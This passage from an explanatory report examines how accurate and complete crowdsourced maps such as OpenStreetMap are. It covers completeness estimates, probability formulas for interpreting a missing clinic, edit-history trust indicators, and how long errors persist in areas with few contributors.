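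Reference data can also be out of date. In Drogheda, the authorities had reclassified the R166 from a national to a regional road about a year before the Irish study. OSM had the new class but the two commercial maps did not, so a comparison that took either of them as correct would have marked OSM wrong. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on several crowdsourcing platforms, reports the same weakness in studies that match OSM against official data. Some researchers instead train models to predict positional error from a map's own features, but the training still requires trustworthy reference data.

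Disagreements can, however, help improve both datasets. *The London Streets Challenge* (2011), a blog post by an OSM contributor, describes a comparison of OSM street names with an official list. Volunteers could correct OSM or mark the official name as wrong, and the published score took their corrections into account. The approach is sensible, although it relies on volunteers to judge their own disputes with the official list.

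### What has changed since 2010

OSM was much smaller when the early studies were done. By 2023 it had more than nine billion elements, and companies, bulk imports and better imagery had changed how people made the map. Haklay's 6-metre figure is for London and England around 2008, so it is weak evidence about any town today, even one in England.

Recent comparisons mostly find close agreement on roads in wealthy countries. *Automated Route-based Conflation Between Linear Referencing System Maps And OpenStreetMap* (2025) matched over 98% of the 1.78 million road segments in the Virginia transport department's map to OSM, at an average distance of less than 12 metres. Together with the Mannheim figures, this is good evidence that a routing system can use OSM's main roads in such places.

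The Mannheim and Virginia results are not evidence that positions have become more accurate since Haklay's study. The tolerance in Mannheim was 10 metres, and the average distance in Virginia was reported only as under 12 metres. Both are looser than the 6 metres in Haklay's study. The Virginia average also covers only the segments that the software could match, so it excludes those where the maps disagreed too much.

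Crowdsourced maps are less accurate and less complete for less popular subjects. Weigell (2023), in *Data coverage, richness, and quality of OpenStreetMap for special interest tags*, studied the wayside crosses of Bavaria, in a country with an active mapping community. Most of the mapped crosses were within 50 metres of their proper position, which is close enough to find a cross beside a path but poor compared with the figures for roads. Mappers had recorded only a minority of the crosses that exist. Within the state, the median time since the last edit varied from about three years in Upper Bavaria to close to eight in the Upper Palatinate.

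### Names, types and other attributes

Much of what people ask AI systems about a place concerns its attributes, but there is less evidence about how accurately crowdsourced maps record attributes than about how accurately they record position. Gheyas and colleagues report that studies of attribute accuracy remain scarce because it is hard to evaluate. Ariza-López and colleagues note that there are several established standards and well-known instruments for assessing position, but not for assessing attributes. A surveyor can measure the position of a building's corner to within centimetres, but two competent people may disagree about whether the building is a bar or a restaurant.

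Missing attributes are a separate problem from wrong ones. Haklay found that volunteers had covered about 29% of England's area by 2008, and that about 24% of this consisted of lines without a full set of attributes. The street-name project in London counted just over 70% of UK streets as correctly named in OSM. A street could fail that test because it had the wrong name, no name, or no line on the map, so the remaining 30% or so were not necessarily all misnamed.

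The Bavarian crosses show why a missing value can be hard to interpret. Even in the best-documented districts, mappers had recorded a religion for only about a quarter of the crosses. Wherever mappers recorded a religion, it was Christianity. Weigell suggests that many contributors didn't know about the tag or thought it superfluous for a cross. Others may have left it out because OSM data is supposed to be verifiable on the spot, and a cross may have cultural rather than religious meaning.

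Some descriptions also require knowledge that a passer-by lacks. OSM has separate tags for historic wayside crosses and memorial crosses, but a typical contributor often can't tell them apart. The date on a cross may also not be the date it was put up. More visits by mappers who lack the same knowledge wouldn't fix either problem, but a heritage office with a file on the cross might.

Official and volunteered sources can also use different categories for the same thing. Al-Bakri tried to match the categories in OSM with those of the British and Iraqi agencies and found the results discouraging. A type that looks wrong in a comparison may be the mapper's mistake, or it may only reflect a difference between the two classifications.

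### When six metres matters

ISO defines quality as the degree to which data meet requirements, and its standard sets no minimum level. An error that is harmless for one purpose can therefore be serious for another, a principle mapmakers call fitness for use.

Suppose a map places a clinic 6 metres from its true position, and a patient asks how far it is from a house 3 kilometres away. In the worst case the answer is wrong by 6 metres, or

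6 / 3,000 = 0.2%

No patient would notice. Even if the house were also 6 metres out, in the opposite direction, the error would only reach 0.4%.

Now suppose the clinic is in a terrace where each plot is 8 metres wide, and a courier's software has to decide which plot contains it. From the middle of the plot to either side is 4 metres, so a 6-metre error along the street puts the clinic 2 metres inside the neighbour's plot. An error at right angles to the street leaves it on the correct plot, provided the plot is deep enough. If all directions are equally likely, the point lands on a neighbouring plot about 54% of the time. (It crosses the side boundary when 6|cos θ| > 4, where θ is the angle between the error and the street.)

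Relative accuracy could help the courier, because the clinic stays on its own plot if the plots come from the same map and have the same shift. But when the plots come from an accurate land register and the clinic comes from OSM, the clinic no longer falls on its own plot. Combining a volunteered map with a better official one can therefore produce a wrong answer that neither would give alone.

### Why one score per source misleads

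A single accuracy figure for each source, such as "OSM: 80% accurate", can mislead an AI system because it may combine results that measure different things. *Bridge-Centered Metapath Classification Using R-GCN-VGAE for Disaster-Resilient Maintenance Decisions* (2026), which uses OSM to help decide which bridges in the Japanese city of Mito to maintain first, credits Haklay with "80% positional accuracy (within 6m of Ordnance Survey data in London)". This figure merges the overlap of motorways with the average offset, which came from different tests. The paper then uses it to support OSM data about Japan, 18 years later.

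The paper's practical argument is partly sound. Its analysis works at the scale of a street block, about 100 metres, where a 6-metre error would seldom matter. But the analysis also depends on which hospitals, shops and bridges are mapped and whether they are tagged correctly, and neither of Haklay's figures measures that.

Even a carefully calculated score has this problem. Suppose researchers check two sources in one district and find the following shares of correct entries. (The figures are invented.)

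| Fact about a clinic | OSM | Ministry's register |
|---|---|---|
| Location, to within 20 metres | 98% | 75% |
| Name | 95% | 97% |
| Type of facility | 77% | 98% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |

A system that stores only the averages would treat the two sources as equally accurate. But it should take the location from OSM and the type from the register, and it has little reason to prefer either for the name. The figures for the next district could be quite different, and none of the three rows would help with the clinic's closing time.

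## How complete crowdsourced maps are, and what a missing record means

The accuracy figures so far apply only to things that somebody has mapped. For a patient looking for the nearest clinic, an unrecorded clinic is a bigger problem than one mapped six metres out of place, because a search of the map won't return it.

Completeness is the share of things on the ground that the data record:

completeness = number of real things on the map / number of real things

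A map's completeness is hard to measure because the number of features that really exist is usually unknown. Razniewski (2014), in *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, points out that people can seldom find gaps by looking at the data, because "one cannot see what is not present". A second, complete dataset would reveal the gaps, but anyone who had one would normally use it instead.

Some places have a good official map to compare OSM with. In Mannheim, 92.6% of the length of official footpaths had an OSM line within 10 metres, according to *REST*. Most of the world has no such map, so researchers have to estimate how much is missing.

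### Missing roads

Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017), in *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*, used two methods to estimate how complete OpenStreetMap's roads were in nearly every country.

In one method, the researchers picked 45 points in each country, laid OSM's streets over a satellite image of the area around each point, and counted the missing stretches of street between junctions. One view of Kuwait City had 300 stretches, of which OSM lacked two, so the map was about 99% complete there. Because 45 points give only a rough figure for a country, the researchers used a statistical model that also drew on results from countries with similar incomes, internet access and governance. The model then used population density to estimate completeness in places they had not checked.

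The other method used only OSM's own history. When volunteers start to map a country, the total length of road grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off as they run out of roads to add. The simplest curve with this shape is

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L(t) is the length mapped by time t, r sets the speed of growth, t₀ is the moment of fastest growth, and K is the length at which the curve levels off. Fitting the curve to the edit history gives a value for K, which serves as an estimate of the true length of road. If a country has 80,000 kilometres on the map and its curve is heading for 100,000, the map is about 80% complete. The curves in the study were more flexible than this one and allowed up to four sudden jumps, such as those from bulk imports.

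A curve can also level off before the map is complete. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Completeness* page warns that a poorly mapped city may look finished because its active mappers moved away. The risk is probably greater in sparse regions, where mapping can stop if two or three people leave.

The satellite model estimated that OSM contained about 83% of the world's roads in January 2016, with a 95% interval of 81% to 84%. Combining the curves for individual countries gave 87%. In an update with data from May 2017, Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball got 89% from both methods.

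This agreement is good evidence about the world total but weaker evidence about any one country. In the original study, the two estimates were close in only 61 of the 185 countries that had both. The world total depends heavily on a few countries with long road networks, since the United States alone had about 23% of the world's roads. OSM had less than a third of the streets in China, Egypt and Pakistan, but more than 95% of those in Cuba, Ecuador and Syria.

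Road data was most complete in dense cities and the emptiest countryside, and least complete in the small towns and villages in between. Cities have many potential mappers, and a road across empty land is easy to trace from a satellite image. A village can therefore have less complete road data than the wilderness around it, so system designers can't assume that completeness falls steadily with distance from the city. National income had no clear effect except in the emptiest areas.

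The researchers also estimated the true length of each country's roads by dividing the mapped length by the estimated completeness. The world total came to 39.7 million kilometres, or 134% of the figure from the International Road Federation, whose statistics the World Bank republishes. The researchers describe the federation's figure as an undercount of more than 30%, though the shortfall is about 25% of the new total (1 − 1/1.34). OSM draws the two sides of a dual carriageway as separate lines, which counts some roads twice, but the researchers judged that this explained little of the difference.

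Newer comparisons still find large gaps in some countries. *OSM+* (2025) reports that OSM's road coverage is more complete in the United States, Russia and Canada than in China and India. It measured coverage against the federation's road lengths for 2019. If those lengths are still too low, the gaps in China and India are larger than they appear.

### Missing buildings

The world's cities have too many buildings for anyone to check them all by eye. GIScience Blog's *Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data* describes estimating completeness with a model instead, based on Benjamin Herfort's research in 2022 and 2023. The model predicts the building area in each square kilometre from its population, lights at night, land cover, roads and level of human development. Researchers train it on cities with good building data and apply it to the rest. Completeness is the building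 area in OSM divided by the predicted area.

The study measured completeness by building area because building counts depend on how the buildings are drawn. A terrace may be one building in one dataset and twelve in another. In tests on regions left out of the training data, the model's completeness estimates were off by about 7 percentage points on average. The model had no training data from China, so its estimates there are less certain.

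The study covered 13,189 urban centres, with data up to January 2023:

| Completeness of buildings in OSM | Urban centres | Share of the urban population |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 1,848 | 16% |
| 20% to 80% | 2,178 | 36% |
| Below 20% | 9,163 | 48% |

Most urban centres were nearly blank on the map, and building coverage averaged between a fifth and a quarter per centre. Regions with low human development had better coverage than those with high (though not very high) development, probably because humanitarian mappers had worked there. Averages can mislead even within a city. In Las Vegas and Abidjan, some neighbourhoods with almost every building mapped were close to others with almost none.

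When HeiGIT's researchers repeated the work with data up to May 2024, average completeness had risen by only 2.8% since January 2023, a slower rate than in earlier years. Among large cities, Lagos gained the most. Cities in the same country often have quite different histories. Completeness rose by 37.9% in Montreal but changed little in Ottawa and Québec, where it stayed near 50% in one and above 90% in the other. In places with low human development, completeness tended to stay flat, which GIScience Blog attributes to single mapping events.

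Global building counts also show a large shortfall in OSM. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) lists 0.45 billion buildings for OSM and 2.75 billion for its own dataset, which combines OSM with buildings that software traced from satellite images. *Building Bigraphs of the real world* (2025), a dissertation, counts about 643 million in OSM. OSM has 16% or 23% of the GlobalBuildingAtlas total, depending on which OSM count is right. Both percentages would be too low if GlobalBuildingAtlas contained many buildings that don't exist.

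### What machine-traced buildings add

Software can trace every roof in a region without volunteers. Overture Maps is an open dataset that merges OSM's buildings with footprints traced by software. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) compared Overture with reference buildings in 135 places, many of them in poorer countries. In the median place, Overture had 93% of the reference buildings. But only 72% of its own buildings matched one in the reference.

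Some of the other 28% were real buildings. A footprint usually had to overlap a reference building by at least half of their combined area to count as a match, so a badly drawn outline or a house newer than the reference data could fail. The 93% may also be too high, because some of the reference data came from humanitarian mapping in OSM, and Overture may contain the same outlines.

*Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested Overture's February 2026 release against buildings that analysts had drawn by hand. Overture's total building area was about 20% too low overall. It was 37% too low in Asia and 5% too low in North America, but within 1% of the correct total in Africa.

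The African total was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. Overture matched the differences between individual grid squares much less closely in Africa than in North America, with too much building area in some squares and too little in others. Balogun and colleagues found a stronger case in 3D-GloBFP, another global dataset. Its total building area was within 5% of the reference in the median place, yet it contained fewer than half of the reference buildings. Comparing totals can therefore overstate completeness, because false records make up for missing ones.

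Machine-traced outlines also do little to help answer a question about clinics, because a system can have the outline of every building in a village without any record that one of them is a clinic. Even in OSM, only about 13% of buildings have a name or a full street address, according to the dissertation.

### Two readings of an empty result

When a database query for clinics returns nothing, a system can interpret the result in two ways. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the data doesn't exist, so there is no clinic. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing is unknown, so there may still be a clinic.

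The closed-world reading is right for data that are complete by design. If an airline's own timetable has no flight to Lima tomorrow, there is almost certainly no such flight. When data are incomplete, the closed-world reading produces false denials. Razniewski gives the invented example of a school administrator whose software reports a 37% fall in top maths grades. The administrator suspects a new teaching method, but the schools haven't sent in their results yet.

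The same map can need both a closed-world and an open-world reading. Emilsson (2026), in *Global maps of travel time to emergency and tertiary hospitals*, extracted all 217,841 hospital records from OSM and found that 11.7% had a tag for an emergency department. The share was 72% in Costa Rica, 3.1% in Japan and 2.5% in India. Differences that large must come from tagging habits rather than from the hospitals themselves. On the closed-world reading, where a missing tag means no emergency department, 311 million people in India would live within an hour's drive of a hospital but not of one with an emergency department. Emilsson treats the tagged hospitals as a lower bound on access to emergency care and advises reporting the share of hospitals with the tag next to any result.

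Helipads were different because mappers had checked for them. Between 2016 and 2026, they looked at aerial images of 22,502 hospitals with the emergency tag. They found that 3,497 already had a helipad on the map, added one at another 1,741, and confirmed that 17,264 had none. Before the check, OSM therefore had only about two thirds of these hospitals' helipads. If OSM now shows no helipad at one of these hospitals, that is good evidence that none was there when the mapper looked.

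An empty result can also come from the way a system searches. In the merged facility list for Senegal, only 51.7% of facilities had coordinates, according to *A consolidated and geolocated facility list in Senegal from triangulating secondary data*. The share was 32.5% for health posts in Dakar. A search for every facility within two kilometres would miss those without coordinates, even though they are on the list.

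### The chance that an unmapped clinic exists

We can calculate an answer between these two readings. Suppose a user asks whether a village has a clinic, and the map shows none. Let p be the probability, before looking at the map, that the village has one, and let c be the map's completeness for clinics in similar places. Assume for now that the map contains no false clinics.

There are two ways for the map to show no clinic:

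- The village has a clinic and the map lacks it. The probability is p(1 − c).
- The village has no clinic. The probability is 1 − p.

The chance that a clinic exists, given that the map shows none, is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

P(clinic exists | none on the map) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose p = 0.6, so that 60 of 100 such villages have a clinic. If c = 0.9, the map shows 54 of the clinics and misses 6. It shows no clinic in 46 villages, the 6 whose clinics it misses and the 40 that have none, so a village with no clinic on the map has a 6/46, or about 13%, chance of having one. If c = 0.2, the map misses 48 clinics and shows none in 88 villages. The chance is then 48/88, or about 55%, only slightly lower than the 60% before checking the map.

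At c = 1 the formula gives zero, which is the closed-world reading. At c = 0 it gives p, because a map that never records clinics provides no evidence about them. Search teams use the same calculation to look for lost ships. If they scan a patch of seabed and find nothing, the wreck is less likely to be there, but only slightly so if the water is too deep for their instruments to work well.

The value of p depends on how large an area the question covers. *OpenHamoye* (2026), a data project for Nigeria, places 46,146 health facilities on a fine grid, occupying 4.66% of the cells. Most of the other cells would be empty even on a perfect map, because there are far more cells than facilities. A planner can learn little from an empty cell about whether its residents can reach care in the next one. *OpenHamoye* recommends using the counts to decide where to look, not to declare that a population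 lacks services.

### When records are not missing at random

The formula uses one value of c, which assumes that every clinic is equally likely to be on the map or, in statistical terms, that records are missing at random. In practice, mappers tend to record important and official things first.

Zhou and Lin (2019), in *Investigating the completeness and omission roads of OpenStreetMap data in Hubei, China*, compared OSM with Baidu's commercial map in the urban parts of 16 areas. They counted a street block as complete only if OSM had every road inside it. By this measure, completeness was below 40% in 13 areas. When they counted only roads busy enough for Baidu to show traffic conditions, it was above 80% in 14. More than 90% of the missing public roads had a single lane, and many of the missing private ones were inside gated housing estates. A system that used the overall figure for every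 road would give a missing record too little weight as evidence that a main road doesn't exist, and too much weight when the road is a small one.

The same pattern can disadvantage poorer people. *An Interactive Framework for Personalised Urban Accessibility Assessment* (2025) used open map data to score an Indian city for residents with different needs. For a resident who required daily essentials nearby, 96.7% of the city scored zero. The map showed implausibly few shops for a city where small independent shops supply most daily needs, although some shops really were scarce. Schools, parks and formal businesses had better coverage, so the tool worked better for people who relied less on informal shops.

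In an invented district, three quarters of the clinics are public and the rest are private. The map includes 95% of the public clinics but only 35% of the private ones, which averages to 80% of all clinics. With p = 0.6, a system that used the 80% average would put the chance of an unmapped private clinic at 23%. Using the 35% figure for private clinics instead gives a chance of 49%.

Gaps also cluster. If a map omits each of a village's two clinics independently with probability 0.5, it omits both a quarter of the time. But if clinics are usually missing because nobody has mapped the village, the chance that both are missing is closer to a half. When a map shows no clinics, shops or street names in a village, the absence of any one of them is weak evidence that the village lacks it.

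### When some records are false

The other assumption was that the map contains no false clinics. In reality it may show one that has closed, or that never existed. Let f be the probability that the map shows a clinic in a village that has none. The formula becomes

P(clinic exists | none on the map) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 0.6, c = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this gives 14% instead of 13%. False records therefore matter little for an empty result, as long as they are fairly rare. They matter more when the map does show a clinic. The chance that it is real is

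P(clinic exists | one on the map) = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

which is 93% with the same values. If c falls to 0.2 and f stays at 0.1, it drops to 75%. In a poorly mapped region, then, a few false records can weaken the evidence from a positive result as well.

*Mapping physical access to healthcare for older adults in sub-Saharan Africa* combined OSM with the Nairobi inventory and counted a health facility that appeared in either, because both sources were judged more likely to miss real facilities than to list false ones. This is a sensible way to raise completeness. If one source lists 27% of clinics, another lists 80%, and their gaps are independent, together they list about 85%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same private clinics.

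The two lists also give a rough upper limit on c. OSM's total was about 27% of the inventory's 92,245 facilities in the countries studied. If every inventory entry was a real, distinct facility, OSM had at most about 27% of the region's facilities in 2020. In that case, with p = 0.6, the chance that an unmapped facility existed was at least 52%.

### When a system should abstain

To use the formula, a system needs a value of c for the kind of thing the user asked about, in that area and at about that date. It can't use the worldwide figure for roads, or a city's figure for buildings, to answer a question about clinics. It also needs a value of p from a source other than the map, such as a survey of how many villages of that size have a clinic. If it took p from the same incomplete map, it would count the missing clinics as evidence that clinics are rare.

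Finally, someone has to decide how large a risk of a false denial is acceptable. If the limit is t, and t is smaller than p, the system can say that there is no clinic only when

c ≥ (p − t) / [p(1 − t)]

For a limit of 5%, the results are:

| Chance that the thing exists, before looking | Chance if none is on the map and c = 0.2 | Chance if none is on the map and c = 0.9 | Completeness needed to deny it |
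|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 53% |
| 60% | 55% | 13% | 96.5% |
| 95% | 94% | 66% | 99.7% |

A half-complete map is therefore enough to rule out something rare, such as a heliport in a small village, but hardly any map is complete enough to rule out something that nearly every place has. If a map shows no pharmacy in a town of 50,000 people, the most likely explanation is a gap in the map, even if the map is 90% complete.

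Often nobody has measured c for the place in question, but the system can try the lowest and highest plausible values. For the clinic with p = 0.6, raising c from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the chance that the village has a clinic from 55% to 13%. Both figures are well above the 5% limit, so the system should abstain from saying whether the village has one. It can still report that the map shows none and name the nearest clinic on record. If the whole range falls below the limit, the system can answer no without knowing c exactly.

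The limit should depend on what the user might do with the answer. Someone choosing where to have coffee loses little if the system overlooks a café. A parent with a sick child who is told there is no clinic nearby may pass one on a long journey to another, so even a 5% limit may be too high for that question.

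## How crowdsourced entries earn trust, and why errors last where contributors are few

Even when a map shows a clinic, it may give the wrong name, type or closing time. Most places have no survey or official list to check the entry against, so readers and software rely on indirect signs, such as who wrote it and how many others have edited it since. These signs are less informative where there are few mappers, because a correct entry and a wrong one can have identical edit histories. A wrong entry there may stay on the map for years.

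### How readers decide what to believe

Few people check a fact on a map before they rely on it. According to Andrew Flanagin and Miriam Metzger, who study how people judge online information, readers use shortcuts instead. They trust sources that have a good reputation or that other people recommend, and claims that match what they have seen elsewhere. In an experiment they published in 2007, a website's design and depth of content contributed more to its credibility than readers' familiarity with the organisation behind it.

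In a 2008 paper on volunteered maps, Flanagin and Metzger argued that people are more likely to trust volunteered geographic information than other material from the public, because geographic facts seem objective and repeatable (summarised by Goodchild and Li in *Assuring the Quality of Volunteered Geographic Information*). This explains why readers trust a map, but an entry that anyone could check may never have been checked. Flanagin and Metzger also warned that information without professional gatekeepers is prone to be out of date, incomplete or inaccurate (quoted by Mooney, Corcoran and Winstanley, 2010, in *Towards Quality Metrics for OpenStreetMap*).

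Most of these shortcuts fail on a map. OSM uses the same style for a street that twenty people have checked and one that somebody traced once from a blurred image, so appearance gives no clue to reliability. Consistency misleads when maps copy from each other, as they did with Sandy Island.

A contributor's reputation can also mislead. In 2009 a contributor to Wikimapia, a volunteer project that outlines and describes places, outlined the Ocean Meadows golf course in Goleta, California, but labelled it Glen Annie, a different course about 2 kilometres to the north. The description mentioned rolling foothills and a view of the Pacific, neither of which Ocean Meadows has. The contributor had made more than 40,000 contributions and held the rank of Advanced User, which Wikimapia awards mostly on the recommendation of other Advanced Users. Goodchild and Li suspect that this rank led people to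 trust the entry more than they should have. The error was still there when they wrote their paper, although a second entry had appeared in the right place in late 2011, perhaps because they had drawn attention to the case.

### Crowds, gatekeepers and geography

Goodchild and Li compare three ways to assure the quality of volunteered maps. The crowd approach relies on other contributors to notice and correct errors. It failed in Goleta, a fairly densely populated area, probably because few Wikimapia users knew the local golf courses. Wikimapia also rewarded people mainly for adding places, and its design may have made errors hard to remove.

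The social approach gives trusted people the power to review or overrule others. OSM has only a light version. Its Data Working Group, which had eight members at the time, handled disputes, vandalism and copyright violations, while every other registered user could edit freely. Google's Map Maker went further by reserving the final decision on volunteers' edits for Google employees. Projects usually choose gatekeepers from their most active contributors, who are a small minority. Mooney and Corcoran, cited by Goodchild and Li, found that 12% of contributors made 84% of the edits to heavily edited features in the British Isles. But prolific contributors are not necessarily accurate, and Goodchild and Li would prefer reviewers to vary from place to place, since residents know their own area best.

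The geographic approach checks whether a claim fits what people already know about the place. Navigation companies check drivers' corrections against hundreds of rules, such as that a slip road must leave a motorway at a small angle in the direction of traffic. Goodchild and Li describe a photograph of "Joe's Café" that its uploader had placed in a park beside the Santa Barbara Mission, where there are no businesses. Software could have flagged the location automatically. It could also have compared the golf course's street address with its outline, or calculated whether the ocean was visible from there.

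This approach is attractive for regions with few contributors because it needs no local mappers, but it can miss false claims that are plausible. Goodchild and Li tested a map of Allestone, an imaginary country that a five-year-old boy invented around 1800. Its coastline was irregular in the same way as real coastlines, its streams branched in realistic proportions, and its 321 named places were spaced much like real settlements. They could not rule out from these features that Allestone was real. A wrong closing time would be even harder to catch, because five o'clock and six o'clock are equally plausible.

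### Reading trust from the edit history

An intrinsic indicator is a sign of quality that comes from the data and its edit history alone, without reference data. Keßler, Trame and Kauppinen (2011), in *Provenance and Trust in Volunteered Geographic Information*, proposed calculating how far to trust each OSM feature solely from its history, and using the result as a substitute for a measurement of quality. Later work settled on five counts. Each has a standard interpretation, but each also has other possible causes:

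| Count | Standard interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | People have repeatedly improved the entry | One person drew it in many small steps |
| Editors | Several people agree on it | They all traced the same image |
| Confirmations (later edits within 50 metres) | Someone saw the entry and left it alone | The mapper was looking at something else |
| Tag corrections | Mappers are unsure what the thing is | Someone fixed a mistake |
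| Rollbacks (returns to an earlier tag) | Mappers disagree | Someone undid vandalism |

The contributor's record would be a natural sixth. OSMCha, a tool that volunteers use to review recent changes, shows how many edits a user has made and whether reviewers have flagged any as harmful. But Gheyas and colleagues found that OSM has no standard measure of a contributor's reputation. Researchers have tried to infer one, for instance from how much of a person's work later mappers change. In a town with no later mappers, this method would give every contributor a high score, whether or not their work was accurate.

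### A field test in Münster

The best-known test of these counts took place in the old town of Münster, Germany. De Groot (2012) carried it out and described it in a master's thesis, *Evaluation of a Volunteered Geographical Information Trust Measure*. Keßler and de Groot (2013) presented it to a wider audience in *Trust as a Proxy Measure for the Quality of VGI*.

De Groot selected the 74 features with at least six versions, including streets, restaurants and churches. Each feature got a class from 1 to 5 for its number of versions, editors, confirmations, corrections and rollbacks. More versions, editors and confirmations raised the class, while more corrections and rollbacks lowered it. De Groot then added the five classes with equal weight to get a trust score, also from 1 to 5.

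Then de Groot visited the features. Of these, 57 had fully correct tags, 9 had ambiguous tags, 2 had a minor tag wrong, and 6 had the wrong main tag, such as the wrong type of business. All but one were in the right place relative to their surroundings. De Groot also looked at what mappers usually recorded to work out which tags each type of feature should have, and found about 37% of them missing. De Groot combined these three results into a quality score.

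To compare the two scores, de Groot used Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of features and checks whether both scores put them in the same order:

τ = (c − d) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here c is the number of pairs in the same order, d the number in opposite orders, and n the number of features. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

For all 74 features, τ was about 0.164, too low to rule out chance. De Groot then set aside 20 features as outliers, and τ rose to 0.520 for the remaining 54. Keßler and de Groot reported this as a moderate but significant correlation and said they could not yet explain the outliers.

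The higher figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 features were those on which the two scores disagreed. Removing them was bound to raise τ. Even two completely unrelated rankings of 74 things would reach a τ of about 0.36, on average, after someone discarded the 20 things they disagreed on most. (This assumes no ties. De Groot's five-point scores had many, so the comparison is rough.)

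Most of the serious mismatches were good entries with low trust scores, either because they had few versions or confirmations or because mappers had corrected their tags. De Groot tried giving the corrections less weight, but that made the trust and quality scores agree less. One retail area had twelve versions, all by the same person and mostly changes to its outline. The quality score also included the number of missing tags, and a feature that mappers edit often has more chances to gain tags. Some of the agreement may therefore come from fuller descriptions rather than more accurate ones.

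The choice of features is the greatest limitation for sparse regions. The test required six versions, so it left out every feature that had been edited only once or twice. That is reasonable for a study of edit histories, but the result can't be extended to villages where hardly any features have an edit history.

### Mountain names in Japan

Yamashita, Seto and colleagues (2022) got a similarly discouraging result from a much larger test. In *Quality assessment of volunteered geographic information for outdoor activities*, they compared 6,903 mountain peaks in OSM with names and positions from Japan's national mapping agency. They chose peaks partly because they often have no other mapped features nearby, as in many sparse regions.

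The names volunteers entered matched the official ones for 95.3% of the peaks, and the positions they entered were on average 19 metres from the official ones. The five counts did little to separate good entries from bad. As the theory predicts, names tended to agree better for peaks with more versions and more editors, and worse for peaks with more tag corrections. But peaks with more versions also tended to be further from their official location, contrary to the theory.

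Yamashita and colleagues then used the numbers of versions, editors and tag corrections to predict whether the names of other peaks would match those of nearby official survey points. The predictions were right for only 10.5% of the 86 peaks in one test and 12.8% of the 94 in another. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so these low scores suggest a problem with the tests themselves, probably because many survey points have different names from the mountains they stand on. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is a better guide. It was below 0.01 in both tests, so the counts had practically no predictive power.

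The test also contained few errors for the indicators to detect, since more than 95% of names were correct. Most mismatches were only differences in writing, such as Latin letters instead of Japanese characters. So the study doesn't prove that edit histories are useless everywhere, but together with the Münster result, it is good reason not to turn these five counts into a general trust score.

### Do many eyes find errors?

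Most of these indicators are based on an idea from software development that Eric Raymond named Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The law is that given enough eyes, all bugs are shallow, meaning that if enough people inspect something, one of them will spot the error and know how to fix it.

Muki Haklay and three colleagues tested the law on OSM in 2010. According to a post on OpenStreetMap's blog, they found that positions were more accurate in areas with more contributors per square kilometre. Goodchild and Li report that accuracy stopped improving beyond 13 contributors. The study counted people who had worked in the same area and may not all have looked at the same road, but Goodchild and Li describe them as editors of a single feature.

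This is fair evidence that the first few contributors to an area improve positional accuracy a great deal and that the fiftieth adds little. One reason for the plateau may be that mappers don't notice small errors, so they leave a road where it is if it looks right on the screen. Another is that extra mappers can't correct an offset in the image they are all tracing.

The finding doesn't prove that the extra contributors caused the improvement. Areas with many mappers are mostly towns, which may also have sharper imagery and more distinct landmarks. The finding also concerns only the positions of features, and more contributors can make a feature's attributes less stable. Goodchild and Li mention "tag wars" in OSM, in which two people repeatedly change a feature's type because they disagree about what it is.

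The law depends on how many people could notice a particular error, and that number may be small even in a capital city. Goodchild and Li point out that a fact can be obscure because few people live nearby, because it is true only briefly, or because few people care about it. Thousands of people pass a city clinic every day, but only those who arrive late learn that it closes at half past four, and very few of them edit maps.

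### What a single edit means

In a region with few contributors, most entries have only one version. This could mean that the first mapper got everything right, or that nobody has checked the entry since.

Even in a country with many mappers, many entries are never edited after they are added. Weigell's study of Bavarian wayside crosses found that mappers had never edited 65% to 80% of the crosses after adding them, depending on the district, compared with only 20% to 50% of post boxes in the same districts. Mappers have a reason to update post boxes because collection times change, but they have little reason to return to a cross. An old entry with only one edit is therefore less worrying for a cross than for a shop.

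The number of people who have ever contributed can also overstate how many are watching. In Upper Bavaria 608 people had contributed crosses, and in Middle Franconia 117, but in every district a handful of them supplied most of the data. The total number of contributors does not fall if one of those few leaves.

### How long an error lasts

A simple model shows how strongly the life of an error depends on the number of people watching. Suppose N people a year come across an entry and could notice that it is wrong, and each of them fixes it with probability r. Corrections then arrive at an average rate of Nr a year, and the expected wait for the first one is

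expected wait = 1 / (Nr) years

In the city, where N = 200 and r = 0.02, the wait is three months. In the village, where N = 2 and r is the same, it is 25 years, because there are a hundred times fewer people, though they are just as careful.

If corrections arrive at random at this rate, the chance that an error is still there after t years is

P(error survives t years) = e^(−Nrt)

Facts also change, which creates new errors. If a clinic changes its hours u times a year on average, and each change makes the entry wrong until someone updates it, then in the long run the entry is wrong for a share of the time equal to

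share of time wrong = u / (u + Nr)

For a clinic that changes its hours once every five years (u = 0.2), with r = 0.02 throughout, the model gives:

| People a year who could notice | Expected wait for a correction | Chance that an error lasts five years | Share of time the hours are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 months | practically zero | 5% |
| 20 | 2.5 years | 14% | 33% |
| 2 | 25 years | 82% | 83% |

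The same reasoning helps to interpret an entry that nobody has edited since its creation. Suppose that 20% of new entries are wrong, that the facts themselves don't change, and that people edit an entry only to correct it. If q is the share that start out wrong, the chance that an entry is wrong after t years without an edit is

P(wrong | no edit for t years) = q e^(−Nrt) / [q e^(−Nrt) + 1 − q]

After five years without an edit, this chance is almost zero where 200 people a year could notice an error, about 3% where 20 could, and 17% where only two could, which is hardly lower than the original 20%. In a busy area, a long quiet period is therefore good evidence that an entry was right to begin with, but in a village it is almost no evidence. A system that applies a single rule everywhere, such as "trust entries that have been stable for five years", will work well for the city but trust village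 entries far too much.

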